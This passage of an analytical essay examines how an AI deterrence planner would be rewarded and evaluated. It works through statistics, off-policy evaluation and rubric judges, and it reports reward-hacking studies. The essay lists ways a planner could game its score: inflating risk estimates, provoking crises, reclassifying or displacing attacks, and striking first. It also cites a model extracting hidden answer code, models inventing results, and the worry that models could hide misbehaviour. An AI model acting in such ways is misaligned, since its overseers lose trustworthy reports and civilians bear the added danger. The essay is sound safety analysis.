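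The 2021 article also presents a patrol planner, MIRROR, which trains in a simulated park where poachers respond to past patrols and move to neighbouring cells. Its reward is the total amount of wildlife at the end of the planning period, which can be calculated without counting deterred poachers. Because nobody knows exactly how strongly poachers respond, MIRROR considers a range of possible responses. For each one, it calculates a plan's regret, which is how much more wildlife the best possible plan would have saved. It then looks for the plan whose largest regret is smallest. This protects against errors within the chosen range, but if real poachers respond in some other way, a good score in the simulator is weak evidence of how well the plan would work in the park. ARMOR's evaluation depends on the experts' payoffs in the same way.

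### Why poaching is easier to study than war

Despite these doubts, the Ugandan studies could at least estimate a deterrent effect from behaviour, because they had thousands of recorded offences, many similar places to compare, and patrols that varied by place and month. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about credit card fraud, which companies can study more easily than airports can study terrorism. Fraud is frequent, investigators can often tell afterwards which transactions were fraudulent, and a company can test several detection methods on the same data.

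Data from many comparable places can make up for a short record. Suppose a lottery placed garrisons on half of 1,000 similar borders, with the same 5% annual baseline risk and 90% deterrent effect as in the example of the single garrison that needed 65 quiet years. In one year, about 25 of the 500 unguarded borders would be attacked, compared with two or three of the guarded ones.

Attacks between states are rare, and few places are comparable. The border between the two Koreas is not much like the one between Russia and Estonia, or like it was twenty years earlier. Governments vary their deployments mostly according to the trouble they expect, and they keep some in place for decades. Rangers also patrol more where they expect poaching, but they cover so many cells that some get more or less attention for unrelated reasons, such as a flooded road.

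Invasions, unlike snares in a park, are discovered without patrols, so the record of wars is far more complete than the record of snares. This mostly removes the problem of separating detection from deterrence when evaluating deterrence between states.

Some hostile acts between states, such as flights into a neighbour's airspace, are frequent enough to study with the method used in Uganda. An analyst could compare sectors and months that had more fighter patrols with those that had fewer, account for differences in radar coverage, and check whether the flights moved to other sectors. The estimate would apply only to those flights, because a government that stops them in response to patrols may be just as willing to invade as before.

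## What would an AI planner learn from a reward for absent attacks?

A government that wants an AI planner to prevent invasions could reward it when no invasion happens. No one seems to have published an experiment on training a military planner this way, so any answer about what it would learn has to rest on arithmetic and evidence from related fields.

A designer could write such a reward in two ways. An attack penalty subtracts a point for each attack and gives nothing for quiet episodes. Success credit adds a point for each episode that somebody judges to be a deterrence success. Over 1,000 one-year episodes, the garrison that prevents 90% of attacks when the baseline risk is 5% would score about −5 under the attack penalty, and anyone could check the total. Under success credit it should earn 45 points, one for each attack it prevented. But those 45 episodes look just like the other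 950 quiet ones, so a judge could award anywhere from 0 to 995 points, depending on how sceptical they are.

If a judge credits every quiet year, the score is the number of years minus the number of attacks. This ranks planners in the same order as the attack penalty if each serves the same number of years. Success credit differs from the penalty only when the judge tries to separate adversaries that the threat deterred from those that never meant to attack. Nobody can check that judgement, because it depends on what the adversary would have done without the threat.

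### The case for counting attacks

The attack penalty avoids that judgement and can still reward the right planner. Suppose two planners face the same baseline risk, p. One prevents a share d₁ of would-be attacks and the other a share d₂. Their expected scores per year are −p(1 − d₁) and −p(1 − d₂), so the gap between them is

p(d₁ − d₂).

This is how many more attacks per year the better planner prevents. Evaluators can measure the gap without knowing p or identifying any attack that a planner prevented. Vaccine trials work the same way. Researchers compare infections among people who did and didn't get the vaccine, and can conclude that it works without identifying anyone it protected.

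The attack penalty also accounts for provocation. The provocative threat in the earlier example prevented 45 attacks in 1,000 years and provoked 95. Even a perfect judge would give it 45 points of success credit, but under the attack penalty it scores −100, compared with −50 for making no threat. A planner that learned by trial and error would therefore drop this threat, given enough trials, without needing a theory of deterrence.

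This is a good argument, but it requires many trials, a baseline risk that doesn't depend on which planner is in charge, and reliable records of attacks.

### How many years a fair comparison takes

Suppose adversaries attack in 0.5% of years under one planner and in 1% under another. The unit of evidence is a theatre-year, meaning one region under one planner for one year. Stata's *power twoproportions*, a manual entry for a statistics program, gives the usual defaults for comparing two such rates. The significance level is 5%, so there is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The power is 80%, so there is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Using the formula in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions*, an online calculator, each planner needs

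n = [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] × [(1.96 + 0.84)/(a₁ − a₂)]²

theatre-years. Here a₁ and a₂ are the two attack rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for a 5% level and 80% power. The result is about 4,700 theatre-years for each planner, during which the better one would suffer about 23 attacks and the worse one about 47. If each planner ran ten theatres, the comparison would take 470 years.

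The number of theatre-years needed depends heavily on the size of the gap. Telling 0.5% from 0.75% takes about 15,600 per planner, while telling 0.5% from 5% takes only about 200. The formula is rough in the second case, because the better planner would suffer just one attack. So the attack penalty might expose a disastrous planner fairly soon, but would be very slow to separate two reasonable ones.

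A shorter trial often fails to show which planner is better. If the planners with attack rates of 0.5% and 1% each serve 100 theatre-years, the better one has fewer attacks 47% of the time, the two tie 35% of the time, and the worse one has fewer attacks 18% of the time.

Even 4,700 is probably optimistic, because such tests assume, according to Stata, that the event is equally likely in every trial and that the trials are independent. But governments and armies change over the years, and a war in one theatre may tempt an adversary to attack in another while the defender is busy.

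Engineers have met the same problem with self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. The fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far. A company can collect data faster by putting more cars on the road, but nobody can duplicate the Korean peninsula to collect more data on deterrence there.

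Researchers who study war have tried to compensate for its rarity by collecting more cases. In *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations*, King and Zeng (2001) describe data sets in which wars are dozens to thousands of times rarer than cases without war. They argue that fear of having too few wars has led researchers to collect huge numbers of observations with only a few, poorly measured explanatory factors. Favoring more cases over better data would also be a mistake for an AI planner, because thousands of extra quiet years between friendly countries would teach it very little.

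Training takes more data than comparing two finished planners because it involves trying many variants. At an attack rate of 0.5%, a batch of 100 one-year trials has a 61% chance of containing no attack. Every choice in that batch then gets the same score, so training can't favour one over another. When an attack does occur, training pushes the planner away from whatever it did that year, even if the attack would have come anyway. These errors average out over enough trials, but after only a few attacks a planner might learn to avoid a garrison that just happened to be in place when they occurred.

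### A weak planner with a peaceful adversary

Suppose planner A prevents 90% of would-be attacks and planner B prevents 50%. A faces a hostile adversary with a baseline risk of attack of 10% a year, while B faces a peaceful one with a baseline risk of 1%.

| | Baseline risk (p) | Deterrent effect (d) | Attacks prevented per 1,000 years | Attacks suffered per 1,000 years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
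| Planner A | 10% | 90% | 90 | 10 | −10 |
| Planner B | 1% | 50% | 5 | 5 | −5 |

Planner B gets the better score although A prevents 18 times as many attacks. If they swapped theatres, B would suffer 50 attacks and A one. The two attack rates are again 1% and 0.5%, so with 4,700 theatre-years each, there would be an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in favour of the wrong planner, and more data would make evaluators more confident in that result.

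This could easily happen in practice, because a cautious military would probably try an untested planner in a quiet theatre first. Assigning planners to theatres at random would solve the problem if there were hundreds of theatres, because the planners would then face about the same baseline risk on average. With only two theatres, the planner that happened to get the quieter one would still tend to score better.

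Evaluators could instead adjust for difficulty by subtracting the attacks a planner suffered from the number they would have expected without any threats. If they put the hostile adversary's baseline risk at 10%, they would expect 100 attacks, and planner A, which suffered 10, earns 90 points. If they put the risk at 2%, they would expect 20 attacks, and A earns only 10 points. The score then depends on a judgement about what would have happened without threats, which the attack penalty was supposed to avoid.

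### Attacks that the records miss

Invasions are hard to overlook, but governments also want to deter sabotage and cyber intrusions, which victims may not notice. Suppose one planner suffers 10 intrusions and detects 9, while another suffers 16 and detects 8. If the reward counts only detected intrusions, the second planner scores better because it missed half of its intrusions.

This distortion can be large. In the Ugandan park that Xu and colleagues studied, heavier patrols raised detections at the time far more than they lowered them later. A patrol planner that lost a point for each recorded snare would therefore learn not to send rangers out.

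The planner's reward would also depend on how an attack is defined. With a threshold of about 200 deaths, like the one Huth and Russett used, the planner would lose no reward for a border raid that killed 150 people.

### Training on past crises

Because new trials are slow, a developer might train the planner on historical crises and score each one with the attack penalty. In an invented record of 2,000 theatre-years, half have a firm alliance and half do not. The years with an alliance include ten crises, six of which end in an attack. The years without one include 100 crises, 20 of which end in an attack.

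Over all 2,000 years, the alliance looks valuable because attacks occur in 0.6% of years with it and 2% without it. But in the crises alone, the average score is −0.6 with an alliance and −0.2 without one. A planner given only the crises would learn that credible commitments predict failure, the reversal that Fearon describes, even though the attack penalty counted every attack correctly.

Adding the quiet years would help, but governments choose their allies for reasons that also affect the risk of war, so the planner would still have to work out what would have happened under a different policy.

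### Judging a new policy from old records

Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, which means judging a new policy from records of decisions made under an old one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2020) describes off-policy evaluation as a counterfactual question about what would have happened under the new policy. Hospitals have a similar reason to want an answer, since testing a new treatment policy on patients can be dangerous.

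The standard method gives more weight to past decisions that the new policy would make more often. Suppose that in 1,000 tense years, past commanders sent a brigade 800 times and a naval patrol 200 times. Eight attacks followed the brigades and ten followed the patrols. A new planner would choose each option half the time. Each brigade year gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each patrol year a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated attack rate is

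(8 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5)/1,000 = 3%.

That is the average of the 1% rate for brigades and the 5% rate for patrols. If past commanders chose between brigades and patrols by lottery, it is a sound estimate of how the new planner would do.

Another planner might send a brigade half the time and withdraw all forces the other half. The brigades contribute 8 × 0.625 = 5 attacks and the withdrawals contribute none, because no past commander withdrew. The estimated attack rate is therefore 0.5%, lower than for brigades alone. A planner that always withdrew would get a perfect score, since no attacks would be counted against it.

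Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) show in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that unlimited data does not remove this error. In their example, scores run from −1 to 0, as they would under an attack penalty with at most one attack per year. A good policy has a true average of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If at least 60% of the bad policy's choices never appear in the records, the method may select the bad policy. If each of those missing choices would score −1, the estimate leaves out at least 0.6 of the 0.7 points the bad policy loses.

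Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies for actions missing from the records. The first forbids those actions, which is safe but would stop a planner from ever recommending a withdrawal, even if that were the best choice. The second estimates the missing scores from similar actions, and works only as well as the estimates. The third, which they found particularly effective, allows only policies that rarely choose unrecorded actions. Under this remedy, a deterrence planner would stay close to what past commanders did. It could learn which of their habits worked best, but very little about what would happen if a garrison that has never left were withdrawn.

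Later work has not removed this limit. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that common repairs, such as trimming the data, usually change the population under study or yield no definite claims about cases the records don't cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of theoretical results, advises against deploying a new policy when the records cover its choices poorly. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) extends off-policy learning to complex actions such as text from a language model, which is probably the form a planner's advice would take. It still assumes the old policy had some chance of choosing everything the new one might choose.

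It also assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the past choices and their results. Namkoong and colleagues explain why this often fails in hospitals. A patient with sepsis may have undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the sepsis diagnosis and therefore the antibiotics. The heart failure also makes the patient sicker, but it isn't in the records, so an analyst may blame the delay for all of the harm. Similarly, if a commander sent a brigade because of secret intelligence about an invasion, and the military records omit that intelligence, sending brigades will seem to cause attacks.

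The error can grow quickly over a series of decisions because the weights multiply. If hidden information could make each weight wrong by a factor of 1.2, the result after ten decisions could be wrong by a factor of about six. Namkoong and colleagues get more useful answers by assuming that hidden information affected only one decision and calculating the worst case. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, also use bounds, and choose policies that hold up despite hidden factors. Both methods require a limit on how much hidden information mattered. An armed force could do better by adding its old intelligence reports to the records, but these wouldn't help with actions that nobody tried.

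### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers have trained language models very effectively with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines such a reward as 1 if the output matches a known correct answer or passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise.

The attack penalty is verifiable in this sense, at least for open invasions. Unlike a match with the answer key in mathematics, however, a quiet year doesn't show that the planner's recommendation was correct. Success credit is not verifiable at all, because no answer key lists the adversaries that the threat deterred. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) calls the existence of a checkable truth a fundamental condition for the method, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says that the vast majority of real-world tasks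 don't meet it.

For those tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. A second AI model, the judge, decides whether each criterion is met. A rubric for deterrence might give two points if the adversary had a motive to attack, two if it had the means, one if it held back after the threat, and five if it held back because of the threat. The planner could still get five points out of ten if the adversary was only bluffing. The last criterion requires the judge to determine whether the threat caused the restraint, which is the original problem, and the judge has no better access to the answer than a historian does.

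Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of a judge's mistakes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The researchers trained a language model to answer medical and scientific questions, with points awarded by either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and counted how many of these credits a panel of three more advanced models unanimously rejected.

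| Judge and subject | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak judge, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong judge, science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The panel could be wrong too, but a separate medical benchmark supports its verdict. With the weak judge, the model's benchmark score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training score kept rising. With the strong judge, the benchmark score kept improving.

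The most common mistake, a third of the 53,447 wrong credits, was to accept an answer that met only one of two required conditions. This is a concern for crediting deterrence successes, which also have two conditions, because the absence of an attack is the easy one to confirm. Medical answers are very different from military crises, so the percentages may not carry over. But the medical judges had a better panel to check them, whereas two teams of deterrence specialists could not agree on a single success in the same set of crises.

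A better judge would not fix a bad rubric. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, evaluators that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A planner might likewise learn to write thorough accounts of an adversary's motives and means without getting better at deterring it.

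### Do human commanders have the same problem?

A commander who guards a border for three years without an attack can't prove that their work was the reason. Suppose that 10 of 100 commanders would keep the yearly chance of an attack at 0.5% and the other 90 would keep it at 1%. After three years, about 97 of the 100 would have had no attack, and 87 of those 97 would be from the less able group. A government that promoted commanders for clean records would be choosing almost at random.

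Governments don't usually judge officers by that number alone, though. Superiors can read a general's plans and question the reasoning, and they can do the same with an AI planner that explains its recommendations. Officers also learn about deterrence from history and exercises, not mainly from attacks on a single border. A planner built on a language model will have learned a lot of military history too, so it differs less from a general than a system that started with no knowledge would.

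The bigger difference is that training uses the score to change the planner. A general gets a few evaluations in a career and may ignore them. A training procedure changes the planner after every batch, always towards whatever scored higher, and can repeat this thousands of times. If the score departs from real deterrence, a general might never notice or might refuse to take advantage of it, but repeated training will tend to produce a planner that exploits the gap. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge on models two and four times as large, the share of wrong new credits again rose by about 25 percentage points. The kinds of mistake the judge made hardly changed during training, but the models produced more answers that took advantage of them.

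## How could a planner raise its score without deterring anyone?

Both reward rules let a planner score well without deterring anyone. Under the attack penalty, it can gain from anything that keeps the count of attacks down. Under success credit, it can also gain by making an ordinary quiet episode look like a narrowly avoided attack. No one has reported a military planner exploiting either rule, so these possibilities are inferred from how the rules award points. A planner could come to exploit them without intending to cheat.

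### Overstating the original danger

Evaluators who adjust for the difficulty of a theatre need an estimate of the baseline risk, which is the chance of an attack without any deterrent threat. If the planner supplies that estimate, it can raise its score by raising the estimate. Suppose success credit equals the estimated number of attacks without a threat minus the number that occurred, and one attack occurs in 100 theatre-years. If the planner estimates the baseline risk at 5% per theatre-year, it earns 5 − 1 = 4 points. If it estimates 20%, it earns 20 − 1 = 19, although nothing in the world has changed. Each percentage point added to the estimate raises the score by one point, as much as preventing the one attack would have.

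The overseer would see grim forecasts and a good record, which an excellent planner facing a dangerous adversary would also produce. The lower estimate implies a deterrent effect of 80% and the higher one 95%, and the record is consistent with both. The overseer can't check the forecasts against events, because they describe years without a threat and the defender kept its threat in place throughout. The attack penalty avoids this problem because it uses no estimate.

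A well-documented human parallel is the "missile gap", the belief in Washington around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Air Force intelligence predicted in late 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 500 missiles in 1960, but it had deployed two by the end of that year.

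The agencies still disagreed widely in June 1961. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a joint estimate that included the agencies' dissents, put the number of working Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. The Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs and long-range bombers, said at least 120. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, said "a few". The Air Force argued that Soviet secrecy and patchy intelligence coverage would hide all but a small part of the programme. The Army and Navy thought American intelligence would have detected a large programme, so they took the near absence of evidence as a sign that the programme was small.

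In September, the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the main figure to between 10 and 25, based on new intelligence. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 and citing Moscow's aggressive foreign policy as one reason. Two years later, another National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), concluded that deployment of these first-generation missiles had stopped at four launchers, all at one complex.

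The service that stood to gain most from a large Soviet force gave the highest estimate, but this doesn't prove that it inflated the number. The State Department, which bought no missiles, still estimated 75 to 125. Its intelligence director argued that policymakers also needed to know the largest force the evidence allowed, which is a respectable reason to consider high numbers. Success credit would favour a high estimate whether it came from caution or self-interest. Reconnaissance could eventually check the missile estimates by finding and counting missiles, but it can't count the attacks a government would have made if nobody had threatened it.

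### Provoking crises that end quietly

Suppose success credit gives 1 point for each crisis that ends without an attack and takes away 10 for each attack. A planner that leaves a calm rival alone scores 0. If it provokes ten crises, each with a 5% chance of ending in an attack, its expected score is

10 × (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10) = 4.5.

The ten crises also create a 40% chance of at least one attack. If the planner got no credit for crises that end quietly, the ten would lower its score by 5 points on average, so the incentive comes entirely from that credit.

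Increasing the penalty for attacks only changes which crises raise the planner's score. At 19 points per attack, the ten crises would add nothing on average, but ten milder ones, each with a 1% chance of attack, would still add about 8 points.

The overseer would see a run of confrontations in which the planner recommended firmness and the rival backed down. Many of them might well have counted as successes under Huth and Russett's rules. A rise in the number of crises would be a warning sign, but a more aggressive rival could also explain it, and each side usually blames the other.

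Factories have responded to a similar incentive. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies could earn tradable carbon credits for destroying greenhouse gases that their plants produced as waste, and the credits could be worth more than it cost to destroy the gases. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports research by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss on Russian plants that produced more waste gas once they could earn credits. At one plant, waste sulphur hexafluoride rose from 2% of the useful output of the gas before credits were available to 16.9% afterwards. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million extra credits.

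*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants under the Clean Development Mechanism, a related scheme for developing countries, produced significantly less of another waste gas during periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. An overseer could similarly check whether crises become rarer when the planner gets no credit for them, although crises are so infrequent that this might take many years.

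### Conceding what the adversary wants

A planner could advise an ally to hand over a disputed island. A government that gets what it demands has little reason to attack, so the planner could keep a perfect record under the attack penalty. It could also earn success credit if the judge considers only whether fighting followed.

The overseer would see a quiet theatre and, if the concession was public, a treaty. Smaller concessions, such as ending a patrol or not sending a diplomatic protest, are harder to notice. Not every concession is cheating, though, and a planner that could never recommend a compromise would pose a different danger.

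### Striking first

If the attack penalty counts only the adversary's attacks, a planner loses nothing for a war that its own side starts. It could recommend destroying the adversary's forces and then avoid the penalty for years, because the adversary would no longer have the means to attack. A judge awarding success credit might mistake this disarmament for deterrence if the file showed only that a hostile government had forces and then did not attack.

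An overseer would almost certainly notice a first strike, and one hopes a commander would refuse to order it. Evaluators can remove most of the incentive to strike first by subtracting points for any outbreak of fighting, whoever starts it. They would still have to decide whether sabotage or a cyber operation that disables the other side's radar counts as fighting.

### Moving attacks to where they do not count

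The attack penalty usually covers a list of targets, so an adversary can attack something else without lowering the planner's score. Poachers in Uganda may have moved to neighbouring areas when rangers patrolled heavily, and a state has many more options than a poacher.

Suppose a planner is responsible for three of a region's five ports, and a rival would raid each port twice in a decade. If the planner sends every patrol to its own three ports, raids there might fall from six to zero while raids on the other two rise from four to nine. The planner's score improves by six raids, but the region suffers only one fewer. The patrols deterred raids on three ports but barely changed how often the rival attacked.

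The planner's overseer would see a clear improvement, while whoever runs the other two ports would see things get worse. Combining their records would reveal the shift. A change in the rival's method or timing is harder to spot, because an agency that counts raids may not also count mines or cyber intrusions, and a raid postponed by six months may look like a new one.

### Classifying incidents as less than attacks

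A planner can also improve its score under the attack penalty by influencing which incidents are recorded as attacks. It might draft the incident reports or recommend the categories that officers use. The overseer would see recorded attacks fall, perhaps while "accidents", "border violations" or incidents of unknown origin rise.

The American military's records of the Iraq war show how much a count of violence can depend on the recording standard. The Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel that reported in 2006, found that the standard kept many violent events out of the database. The murder of an Iraqi did not necessarily count as an attack. The database also excluded sectarian assaults if analysts couldn't determine who was behind them, and roadside bomb, rocket or mortar attacks that hurt no American personnel. For one day in July 2006, officials reported 93 attacks or significant acts of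 violence, but a careful review of that day's reports found 1,100 acts of violence.

This covers only one day, and some of the 1,100 acts may have been crimes that would not count as attacks under any sensible definition. The panel objected that officials collected the information in a way that "minimizes its discrepancy with policy goals", which can happen without false entries. It did not accuse anyone of falsifying reports.

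Honest mistakes can have the same effect. CBS News reported that the American-led coalition in Afghanistan withdrew a claim that enemy attacks fell by 7% in 2012. Because of what the coalition called a record-keeping error, its figures had left out some data from operations that Afghan forces carried out on their own. With that data included, the number of attacks had not changed since 2011. A mistake that makes the trend look better may last longer than one that makes it look worse, because fewer people have a reason to look for it. Training could have the same bias, since it would reinforce errors that raised the score.

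### Pushing the danger beyond the scoring period

Suppose a planner is responsible for three years, and the chance of an attack is 5% a year. The planner recommends a truce that gives the adversary time to rearm. The risk falls to 1% a year for those three years, then rises to 10% a year for the next ten. During the planner's term, the expected number of attacks falls from 0.15 to 0.03. Over all thirteen years, it rises from 0.65 to 1.03.

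Both reward rules would favour the truce. The overseer would see three quiet years followed by trouble under the next planner, who might get the blame. Buying time can also be wise, since a hostile government may fall or lose interest before it is ready. A longer scoring period would capture more of the later trouble, but thirteen years is too long to wait for each training result.

### Reward hacking by current models

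Current AI models sometimes raise their scores in ways their evaluators have ruled out. The evidence for this comes from software and other computer tasks, and none of it concerns deterrence.

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how it scored the cheating runs.

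| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR does not regard any of the estimates as a robust measurement. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

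METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A clean record, like a quiet border, would then be ambiguous, because the models might have behaved well or hidden their misbehaviour.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking a shortcut, such as skipping a required check or altering the code that measured the result. The share of runs with a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero. R1-Zero's later training relied on rewards, while V3's relied mainly on examples.

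This fits the idea that training on rewards encourages shortcuts, though the sibling models' later training also differed in other ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, calls the comparison suggestive and does not infer from differences between models that larger ones hack rewards more. Thaman also tested only models from 2025 or earlier, each on just 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks.

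In 72% of the episodes with a shortcut, the model explicitly justified it in its written reasoning. One model invented its results and described this as prioritising a valid submission under time pressure. A planner might similarly explain a needless provocation as a show of resolve, so a plausible explanation should not reassure an overseer much.

### What the obvious repairs would fix

Simple repairs can work well. When Thaman made the test environment harder to exploit, the rate of shortcuts fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, and the models completed just as many tasks. But models that had almost never taken shortcuts took more of them when the tasks became harder. Thaman could measure this because a separate program recomputed the correct answers and checked the logs, whereas an overseer of a deterrence planner has the logs but no correct answers.

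An independent estimate of the baseline risk would stop the planner from raising its credit by exaggerating. It would not settle what the risk is, as the agencies' estimates of Soviet launchers in 1961 show. Using an independent estimate could also reward provocation. Suppose a planner prevents 80% of would-be attacks and the baseline risk is 5% per theatre-year. Over 100 theatre-years, it expects to suffer one attack and earn 5 − 1 = 4 points. It then antagonises the adversary until the baseline risk reaches 8%. Even if independent analysts measure this perfectly, the planner now expects to suffer 1.6 attacks and earn 8 − 1.6 = 6.4 points, so it has raised its score by creating more danger.

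Evaluators could prevent this by fixing the baseline before the planner starts. At a fixed 5%, the provocation would lower the expected score to 3.4. Schneider similarly proposed an ambitious benchmark for how much waste gas the chemical plants would have emitted without the scheme. Earlier safeguards had not prevented the abuse, and a comment on his article, also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, reached the same conclusion. But engineers can work out how little waste a well-run plant produces, while nobody has a comparable standard for hostile governments. A fixed baseline would also go out of date. If a peaceful government took power next door, the planner would keep earning credit for deterring attacks that nobody was contemplating.

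A fixed definition of attack, applied by people who don't answer for the planner's score, would prevent anyone from reclassifying incidents afterward, but the score would still miss attacks that the definition leaves out. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives the example of Iraq, where the American military defined sectarian attacks as violence by one ethnic or religious group against another. Fighting among Sunnis or among Shia would usually not count, so by that measure Anbar looked like one of the safest provinces in the country, which it clearly was not. The coalition in Afghanistan likewise did not count bombs that troops found and cleared before they exploded. A broad definition would leave out fewer attacks, but a single score would then have to combine invasions with minor intrusions, and someone would have to decide how many intrusions equal an invasion.

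With a penalty for concessions, a planner could no longer avoid an attack by conceding and still keep its full score, at least when the concession is on record. But the size of the penalty is hard to choose. If the planner loses 10 points for an attack and 3 for giving up an island, it scores better on average by conceding whenever refusal carries more than a 30% chance of attack. If it loses 8 points for the island, that threshold rises to 80%. To choose between 3 and 8, the designers of the reward would have to decide, before any crisis began, how great a risk of war the island is worth.

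## Can simulated crises supply the missing comparison?

A real crisis happens only once, but a computer can run a simulated one twice from the same starting point, first with the threat and then without it. Evaluators could then observe what the adversary does without the threat instead of guessing. Simulated crises also take few resources to run, so a planner could go through thousands of them before anyone acted on its advice.

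### Running the same crisis twice

Take 200 simulated crises, each with a different adversary or a different quarrel. The evaluators save each crisis just before the planner makes its threat. They then run it forward once with the threat and once without, keep everything else the same, and sort the pairs into the four kinds of adversary described earlier. With invented results, the count might look like this:

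| Kind of adversary | Without the threat | With the threat | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attacks | No attack | No attack | 120 |
| Deterred | Attack | No attack | 40 |
| Attacks regardless | Attack | Attack | 20 |
| Provoked | No attack | Attack | 20 |

Without the threat there are 60 attacks, so the baseline risk is 30% per crisis. The threat prevents 40 of those 60, a deterrent effect of 67%. It also provokes 20 attacks, so the total falls only from 60 to 40. Of the 160 crises that end quietly with the threat in place, 40 are deterrence successes. A historian who saw only the runs with the threat would know only that there were 40 attacks and 160 quiet endings. With both sets of runs, evaluators could also check a planner's claimed successes, since any claim above 40 would be wrong.

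The pairs are this informative only if nothing except the threat differs between the two runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. If an adversary ignores threats and attacks by chance in 30% of runs, it will attack only in the run without the threat in 21% of pairs (0.3 × 0.7). In 200 pairs, it would look deterred in about 42 and provoked in another 42, although the threat had no effect.

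With a simple program, the evaluators can avoid this by using the same random numbers in both runs. That works less well for a language model, because the threat changes the text the model reads, and the same random numbers then produce different words. The evaluators can instead run each crisis many times under both conditions and compare the attack rates. In the example, they would find a rate of 30% without the threat and 20% with it, so the threat prevents more attacks than it provokes. But from those rates alone, the number of deterred adversaries could be anywhere from 20, if the threat provoked nobody, to 60, if it provoked 40.

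No one seems to have published paired runs of this kind for deterrent threats. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes fairly close. It puts language models into controlled games and varies features such as whether the players can communicate, though it doesn't claim that the models behave like human leaders.

### Threats in Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the fullest study of threats between language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

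On each turn, each leader assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Both leaders moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

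Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and held steady or escalated after the other 208. They de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included nuclear signalling as well as strikes. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance.

These percentages lack the comparison that a simulation could have provided. The threats helped if opponents in the same positions would have de-escalated 10% of the time without a threat, but made things worse if they would have done so 40% of the time. Payne could have rerun the game from the turn before each threat, but reports no such runs.

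De-escalation is also a strict test for a deterrent threat, which is meant only to keep the adversary from going further. An opponent that planned to escalate but held steady because of the threat was deterred, yet Payne counts it among the 208 failures. The 27% is therefore closer to a success rate for compellence. It also mostly reflects reactions to GPT-5.2, which made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to follow through. Claude's 34 threats led to de-escalation only slightly more often, 29% of the time.

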